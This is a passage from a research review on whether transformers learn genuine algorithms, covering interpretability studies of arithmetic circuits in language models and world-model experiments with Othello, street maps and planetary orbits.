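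This is because the network learns a separate link between positions for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5. With many lengths, each link gets little training, while all the examples with a given trigger strengthen the same match between its two appearances. With more triggers, each match gets less training, so the data must be more varied to compensate.

The middle symbol is the right answer in every training example, so variety doesn't work here by ruling out the wrong method, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' conjecture. The transformer has to learn "take the middle" as many separate links, though for a person it is one short rule. This fits RASP-L, which doesn't allow such arithmetic with positions.

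The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives each symbol together with the one before it. A normal network would need another layer to find the preceding symbol. The proof also assumes that each of two sets of weights is trained in a single large step. Experiments with ordinary gradient-based training showed a similar switch between methods.

### Recovering programs from trained networks

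Most of this evidence concerns what transformers do, and leaves open whether they carry out anything like a RASP program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a way to turn a trained transformer back into one:

1. They rewrite the network's calculations as a program, with a variable for every route that information can take through the layers. For the translation to be exact, the network must still work after they replace its normalisation steps, which rescale values between layers, with simpler ones.
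2. They remove the parts that have little effect on the output.
3. Where possible, they replace the remaining grids of numbers with standard operations, such as "select the previous position".

The result counted as a success if the shortened program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol, the initial program had 16,201,616 lines and the final one had three. The final program counts how often each symbol appears and picks the one with the highest count.

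Researchers trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting. Others involved formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as the set of all correctly nested brackets.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Program recovered from these | Didn't generalise | Program recovered from these |
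|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The recovered programs are often easy to recognise. The one for copying strings without repeats is an induction head. The one for brackets nested up to four deep compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, much as the C-RASP program does. The counting program includes the lookup table that the task requires, which maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on.

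This is strong evidence that small transformers can learn short programs from examples. The initial translation comes directly from the weights, which weakens the objection that a flexible mapping, rather than the network, performs the computation, although later steps refit some parts. But a program can disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs and still count as a success. Networks also generalised on five formal languages for which the method found no short program. The method may have missed one, or the networks may generalise in some other way. Nobody has yet shown that the technique works on a large language model.

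### Whether a shortcut can be an algorithm

Phan and colleagues attribute their transformer's failure on longer lists to a shortcut. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use the same word for a method that can be exactly correct. They study finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of states that change state according to each input symbol. A machine for parity has the states "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches it between them.

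The obvious method updates the state one symbol at a time, so 1,024 symbols take 1,024 steps. A transformer usually has far fewer than 1,024 layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives the right states for every input of length *T* using a number of layers that grows more slowly than *T*.

Such a shortcut can combine the changes in pairs. Two flips cancel out, and a flip followed by no change is a flip. Combining neighbouring changes, then neighbouring results, and so on, reduces the changes from 1,024 symbols to one overall change in ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite-state automaton with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length. Parity needs just one layer. Attention averages the bits, which reveals how many are ones, and the neurons then determine whether that number is odd.

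In their experiments, ordinary training found accurate shallow solutions for a wide variety of automata, but these did poorly at unseen lengths. The one-layer method for parity suggests a reason, because if no training input contains more than 25 ones, nothing in the data trains the neurons to classify a count of 26 as even.

A shortcut can also be an algorithm. Combining changes in pairs is a definite procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range, but ten rounds can handle at most 1,024 symbols. A network that used ten rounds could have an algorithm for strings up to that length and still count as taking a shortcut if the task is to handle strings of any length.

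That makes the verdict depend on the range we state, and anyone could defend a poor rule by choosing a narrow enough range. This defence doesn't work for the single-stage sorting method, which fails on some lists of exactly the length it was trained on. A network that memorised every possible input of length *T* would be exactly right within its range, but Liu and colleagues set such cases aside by concentrating on networks whose size doesn't grow exponentially with *T*.

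### What writing out the steps changes

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can spread a calculation over several passes through its layers, reading back each step before writing the next. This provides the loop that RASP lacks. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to solve parity by writing down whether the count was even or odd after each 1, with labels to help them find their place in the input. Most of the networks trained on lengths above 35 then solved inputs of length 50. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, which a short RASP-L program can do directly, writing steps that would seem natural to a person reduced accuracy.

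Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state using chain-of-thought reasoning. How well it handles longer problems depends on the type of change. When only one change can take the state from one value to another, as only one rotation takes a clock hand from 3 to 7, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. By contrast, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects move an object from position 1 to position 5. This ambiguity makes it harder for the network to focus its attention on the relevant step, and it generalises only to problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

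The researchers also proved that the network can extend this range by training on its own answers. In each round, it solves problems twice as long as before and trains on its solutions, until it can handle the maximum length in their set-up. In experiments with five objects, several rounds raised accuracy on long problems to the level reached on the clock-like tasks.

This is weaker evidence of discovery than it may appear, because the original training data contain the correct intermediate values, so people have already broken the task into steps. The network has to learn how to carry out each step and where to find the information for it, but it doesn't have to learn to divide the task into steps.

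The format of the steps matters too. Theorists had already proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can, given suitable weights, carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues showed that this guarantee covers far fewer computations if the method must also generalise to longer problems. With a fixed set of symbols, the methods that C-RASP can describe solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers. Transformers without written steps have the same limit. Tracking five objects probably lies outside this class, but Huang, Wen and colleagues' problems give each intermediate value its own name, so longer problems use more symbols and the limit does not apply.

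Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to copying text that contains repeats and to finding the latest of several values recorded for the same item. Their solution is to give each storage place a unique label and record only changes to its value. If a value starts at 0 and the text records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the value must now be 1. The network can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest one. With an unlimited supply of labels, their idealised learner can learn to simulate any computer program, including on runs longer than those in training. In experiments, these formats also helped transformers generalise on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements, and improved the answers of existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

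## How large language models do arithmetic

Language models can write out their steps, but they also answer short problems such as 226 − 68 immediately. They learn to subtract without anyone programming them to, while being trained to predict text that mostly has nothing to do with arithmetic. Researchers have looked inside several models to find out how they do it, but disagree about whether the models' method should be called an algorithm.

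### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* makes the best-known case that large language models don't use an algorithm to do arithmetic. The researchers studied four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without training them further on arithmetic. They focused on Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. It therefore receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits, and produces an answer such as 158 in a single step.

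With 226 − 68, the analysis works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on 226 − 68 and on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They copy the value of one component from the second run into the first and measure how far the model's preference shifts from 158 towards 38. A large shift means that the component matters.
2. The components that matter form a circuit. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, which holds the equals sign. Neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the answer there.
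3. To check the circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values. Across the four basic operations, the circuit alone accounts for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.
4. They repeat the copying for single neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, are enough to get the right answers.
5. They record which problems make each of these neurons most active. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on a single number, such as whether the first one is even.

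Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly, and the model outputs 158 because many neurons raise its score at once. The researchers drew up a list of such rules and wrote a program to match neurons to them. It classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. A neuron qualified if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with those that fitted the rule. The researchers acknowledge that their list is biased towards patterns that people find easy to recognise.

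If the labels are correct, removing the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy most on the problems that fit that rule, and on average it did. Accuracy on those problems fell by 29 percentage points from an average of 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

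Across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas small networks trained on modular addition memorised their examples first. However, the earliest Pythia copy the researchers analysed came from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic fairly well.

The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table, partly because Llama3-8B makes mistakes. They compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had expected the mistakes to come from too few heuristics applying.

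The labels don't fully explain how the network combines 226 and 68. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 activates before the model gives its answer, so the network must already have combined the two numbers in some way. To explain how, we need to know how the model represents numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number both as a position along a line, which shows roughly how large the number is, and as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height represents size and direction represents, for example, the last digit.

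They propose that the models add by rotation, the "clock" method from small networks trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

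The position along the line can then separate 95 from 195.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them an addition problem and replaced the internal state for its first number with one calculated from the helix formula for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the answer the new number would give by up to 7.21. Copying in the model's real state for that number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

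In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers' helices into one, but they suspect that the neurons use the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The clock method and its rival, the "pizza" method, both start with numbers on circles and differ at this step. The evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds them by rotation, as in the clock method.

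The helix also doesn't capture everything the models represent about numbers. It did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same internal states when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve *x* − *a* = 0. The models don't always add correctly either. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another as it produces a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had tried the technique on a smaller, 18-layer model.

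Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate for 36 + 59 is "in the nineties" and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

This arrangement needs no separate step for carrying. Schoolchildren add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The last-digit path can drop the 1, as long as the estimate is accurate enough to put the answer in the nineties rather than the eighties.

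Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a compatible result in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into the token it would produce if processing stopped there. On larger sums, the tokens at layer 28 were already numbers of about the right size. The exact answer became likely only from about layer 35, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. They didn't look for two separate paths, so the result is evidence that the model makes a rough estimate and then corrects it, but not that it uses the same circuit as Claude.

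When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. If their account of the two paths is right, this reply did not accurately describe how the network had added them.

The mismatch can be explained by the training text, which contains many explanations of carrying written by people but no descriptions of the model's own internal paths. A model can therefore learn to explain addition separately from learning to do it, and nothing in ordinary training forces the two to match. We can't use a model's explanation of an answer it has already given as evidence of its method unless we confirm it by examining the network's internals.

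### Whether these accounts conflict

The researchers draw opposite conclusions, partly from the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their results striking evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats the wave-like features found by an earlier group as only one part of a collection of heuristics.

But both accounts could describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and modelled the input to each as a combination of a few waves. These approximations gave about 75% of the performance that the real values did. A neuron that follows a wave repeating every 10 numbers in the sum is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so the heuristics program could label it a last-digit rule. If the wave repeats every 100 numbers, the neuron is most active for a broad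 band of sums and looks like a range rule. The helix would then explain how heuristic neurons get the information they respond to.

A made-up set of rules shows how heuristics could combine into an exact answer to 226 − 68:

1. Rounding gives 230 − 70 = 160, so suppose a range rule favours every number from 150 to 180.
2. The last digits are 6 and 8, and 16 − 8 = 8, so the answer ends in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178.
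3. After division by 7, 226 leaves remainder 2 and 68 leaves remainder 5. Since 2 − 5 = −3, and adding 7 gives 4, the answer must leave remainder 4. Of the three candidates, 158 leaves 4, 168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 3.

Only 158 fits all three rules. This example is only an illustration. The researchers found a neuron for the range in Llama3-8B, but nobody has shown that the model combines these particular rules.

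None of the rules requires knowing the answer in advance, and none is sufficient alone, but together they can cover every case. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the combination of last digit and remainder repeats only every 70 numbers. Fifteen ranges of up to 70 numbers cover everything from 0 to 1,000, so with ten last digits and seven remainders there are 32 rules. If each rule that applies to a subtraction adds one point to the numbers it allows, the right answer always gets three points and every other number gets at most two. A lookup table for the same subtractions would need 501,501 entries.

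These 32 rules would therefore be an algorithm for this range, although each one alone is only a heuristic. To be an algorithm, a set of rules must leave no gaps, and each rule must apply every time it should. Llama3-8B does not meet the second condition, because some of its neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule.

A method for adding or subtracting should also work as a step in a longer problem. Someone who knows how to do both would solve 75 + 16 − 48 by doing one operation and then the other. Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems like this one. The model did well on problems with two numbers, but it got at most 12% right in each set of problems with three. In 62% of the three-number problems, the researchers could detect at most one of the numbers reaching the position where the model produces its answer. The model apparently can't use the result of its first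 calculation in a second, at least when it has to answer immediately.

### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Language models are less consistent than a multiplication algorithm, which gives the same result whether a problem is written in symbols, as code or as a word problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplication problems written in symbols, 97% of those written as code and 65% of those written as word problems. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% in symbols and 73% in code.

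One study tested whether a language model uses different neurons for each of three formats of arithmetic problem. It identified the most important neurons for each format, then checked which ones appeared in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

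Naganna and colleagues next took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model mostly uses the same circuit across formats and that failures occur when this circuit ends up in the wrong state.

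The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. The copied values came from a run in which the model had answered correctly for the same numbers, and from layers where that answer was forming. The experiment may simply have copied the answer. If so, it shows that these neurons encode answers similarly in all formats, but not that they calculate them in the same way.

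The neurons' labels are more direct but mixed evidence about the calculation. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although it was 54% for addition. Because a neuron can belong to several families, the researchers also measured partial overlap. It averaged 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is well above chance. The model seems to reuse many, but not all, of its rules when the wording changes.

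### What happens to the carry

Carrying is a good test of whether a model uses the school method, because that method depends on it and a model that only estimates sizes and last digits can do without it. Carrying is also awkward for a model that writes one digit at a time from left to right, because each digit may depend on digits to its right that the model hasn't written yet.

#### A carry that isn't a whole number

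In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the large language model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens and units are worth 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. Rounding it down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full sum is 651. This method is exact if the carry potential is estimated exactly.

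If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should occur mainly when the potential is close to a whole number, and the researchers found this pattern. Errors were rarest around 1.5 and rose steeply near 1 and 2, and most were off by one. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the results best. By their formula, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, while 1.96 leads to one about 21% of the time. A program that carries whole numbers would be equally reliable at both. The fitted noise grew to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

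Wen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry potential from the model's last layer. When the digit the model was about to write was inconsistent with both, they replaced it, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter test, they used true values instead of the estimates. The share of correct digits was 96.0% with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column total, so most of the difficulty lies in the carry.

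Another experiment was meant to show that the model uses the carry potential. It pushed the model's internal state from the cluster typical of one digit and carry towards the cluster for the next. The output changed from 4 to 5, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was close to a whole number. But the push was applied in the last layer, where the state is about to be converted into a digit. Pushing it from a cluster of 4s towards a cluster of 5s would probably change a 4 to a 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with carrying, so the pattern of errors is better evidence.

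#### A network that learns to carry

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a much more explicit carry in a small transformer with 4.8 million weights. They trained it from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer with no intermediate steps.

In long multiplication, each column of the answer adds up several products. For 123 × 456:

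| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 6 = 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 3 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 27 | 1 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 28 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Thousands | 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 | 3 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The answer is 56,088. With four-digit numbers, the carry can be as large as 30.

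Without spaces between the digits, the network got 1% of the answers right. With a space between adjacent digits, its best run reached 89%, and two others reached 80% and 78%. The researchers think the spaces help because each one gives the network a separate position for preparing the next digit. Without them, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. They haven't ruled out other explanations, such as the extra positions allowing more computation.

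The network represents the carry as an angle on a ring at the free positions. To test whether it uses this angle, Satariyan and colleagues found pairs of problems with nearly the same column total but different carries, and copied the network's state at a free position from one problem into the other. In the thousands column, replacing a carry of 10 with a carry of 5 changed the digit as the school method predicts in up to 84% of cases. The results were less clear for some other columns, because the network first assembled their carry at a neighbouring position.

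Since the column totals matched, the copied state might have held either the carry or the sum of the total and the carry, and the experiment can't distinguish them. Either way, the network has a definite intermediate value from long multiplication and uses it, which is much closer to a textbook algorithm than to a bag of heuristics. The training data also helped, because Satariyan and colleagues deliberately included many problems with a lot of carrying, which are rare in random samples. They suggest that large language models have never had to learn a systematic carry, because their data and number format didn't require one.

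#### Carries that the model writes down

A language model can also write out the carry in its text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training. The first stage taught the model to imitate good answers, the second used preferences between answers, and the third rewarded answers that a program could check. Each version added numbers of two, four or six digits.

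Simple classifiers could detect the carries from the internal states of the first and last versions about equally well, but changing those states rarely changed the answer as it should. Dalton used pairs of problems in which switching a carry between 0 and 1 should alter only one digit. A technique that searched for the part of the internal state to swap produced the full predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the last. Directly copying the internal states from one problem to another never produced it.

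This test was stricter than the one Satariyan and colleagues used, because the whole answer had to be right. The result still counts against treating the ability to read a carry from the model as proof that the model carries. Dalton notes that the information might be spread out or stored in a form that these techniques miss.

The written reasoning had clearer effects. On problems where the last version finished its response both with and without written reasoning, the reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The earlier versions' gains were not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the first and last versions' gains. Dalton then gave each version's reasoning to the others. All three gave more correct final answers when given the last version's reasoning.

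Dalton tested which steps mattered by blocking the model's attention to chosen parts of its text. Blocking a step that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random step, perhaps because the previous step usually contained the carry too. In the last version, blocking both steps changed the relevant digit significantly more often than blocking two random steps. This also affected other digits, so the effect may not come from the carry alone.

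Claude's description of carrying couldn't have contributed to its answer to 36 + 59, because the description came afterward. Olmo, by contrast, writes its steps before the final answer and can use them as input. The written school method may therefore be part of how Olmo gets its answer, even if we can't find the same method inside the network.

### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Arithmetic |
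|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, numbers up to about 1,000 or less |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Mainly adding two numbers up to 99 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Adding two numbers |
| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 XL | Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 520 |
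| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | Four operations in three formats |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Adding three or more long numbers |
| Satariyan and colleagues | A small transformer trained from scratch | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
| Dalton | Three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Adding numbers of two to six digits |

None of these studies shows how the largest current systems do arithmetic. The models they tested also differ in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. The Llama models receive 226 as one token and can produce 158 without handling separate digits, so they have less need to carry. Qwen3-4B receives and writes each digit as a separate token, so it has to account for carries. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* warns that its conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect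 such models to need additional algorithms to combine the digits.

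## Whether trained models follow a task's rules or a substitute for them

Researchers found many shortcuts in image classifiers before today's language models existed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues examined them across fields of deep learning. For example, a classifier may recognise cows in fields but not on beaches, because the cows in its training pictures usually stood on grass. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes similar findings that networks relied on an image's background or texture instead of the object's own features.

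In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. Given 100 X-rays from each, someone who flagged every image from the first system would catch about 34 of the 35 cases without examining the lungs, though with about 66 false alarms. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

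Nobody can write down an exact rule for recognising pneumonia, so it's hard to say how far a network trained to detect it departs from such a rule. Researchers have therefore turned to board games, street maps and simulated planets, where they know the rules that produced the data.

### A game board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on all the moves before it.

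In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of arbitrary symbols for the squares where players placed discs, and the model learned to predict the next symbol. Nothing in the data described the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without games that opened on square C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

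The researchers then trained small neural networks to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from Othello-GPT's internal values. At the best layer, these classifiers misclassified 1.7% of squares. A flexible classifier might work out the board by itself, just as an unrestricted mapping can do an algorithm's work, but the same kind of classifier misclassified at least 25% of squares on a network with random weights.

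To check whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal values until the classifier reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The technique worked just as well on 1,000 boards that can't occur in legal play (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). No training game could have contained those boards, which suggests that the model applies a general method to whatever board it represents.

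Linear classifiers did badly in this study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they succeed if researchers label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models also learn the board's layout when they learn the game.

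Finding a representation of the board inside the model doesn't explain how the model computes it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis that found a bag of heuristics there, much like the one other researchers found in arithmetic. They also took models that could already predict Othello moves and trained them further on small artificial tasks, each with 100 examples of boards randomly labelled 0 or 1. If a model bases its answers on the board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board by different moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71.

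When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They suggest that these models keep only as much of the board as they need to list legal moves, which is all the training rewarded.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A classifier that misreads 1.7% of 64 squares makes about one mistake per board, so the board represented inside Othello-GPT was already good but imperfect. Also, an intervention tests what a model uses for its original task, while further training tests how quickly it learns a new one, as in Morrison's criterion for implementing an algorithm. A model could use a board to predict moves even if that board is hard to reuse for other tasks.

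### A street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a transformer could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate models on shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes and random walks. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

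A high share of legal turns is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Their stricter test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

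The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one.

To test the effect of detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

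#### A good map and a weak sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They argue that it contains an accurate map but sometimes loses track of where the taxi is on it. They found four kinds of evidence:

- **Intersections.** They averaged the model's internal values over many visits to each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, they were right at least 90% of the time.
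- **Use of the position.** They replaced the taxi's represented position with a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.
- **Streets.** Linear classifiers predicted which intersection a turn leads to in 89% of cases, at intersections that the researchers had not used to fit them.
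- **Direction.** The model also represents the compass direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this signal, its turns stayed legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

The errors occur mainly because the model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, where their signals interfere with one another. Training included almost no long rides that were still far from the destination. On such rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model may then output a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the true position.

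This explanation also casts doubt on the stricter test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the model's internal values for every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The difficulty arose later, on the long rides formed by the route and its continuation.

When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but 28% of the detour rides still failed even with this help, so something else must also be going wrong.

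The original criticism holds up much better for the model trained on shortest routes:

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection identified after a turn | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Success on the detour test | 0% | 63.1% |

The model that almost always found the shortest route had a very poor map. It had a usable signal for the direction of the destination, which apparently helps a lot on ordinary trips. The random-walk model was also larger and trained on more data, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections from a model of the same size trained on the altered shortest routes.

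Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert players avoid most of the legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules. The championship dataset was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games compared with 20 million random ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the players' choices from the effect of dataset size.

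### Orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force between any two bodies, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

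Researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true values as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly.

Next, the researchers trained the model to predict forces in thousands of simulated solar systems. They summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three didn't include distance. Symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any numbers, so this result doesn't show that the model was calculating cosines. The more important finding is that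 no single law fitted its predictions. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law for every sample.

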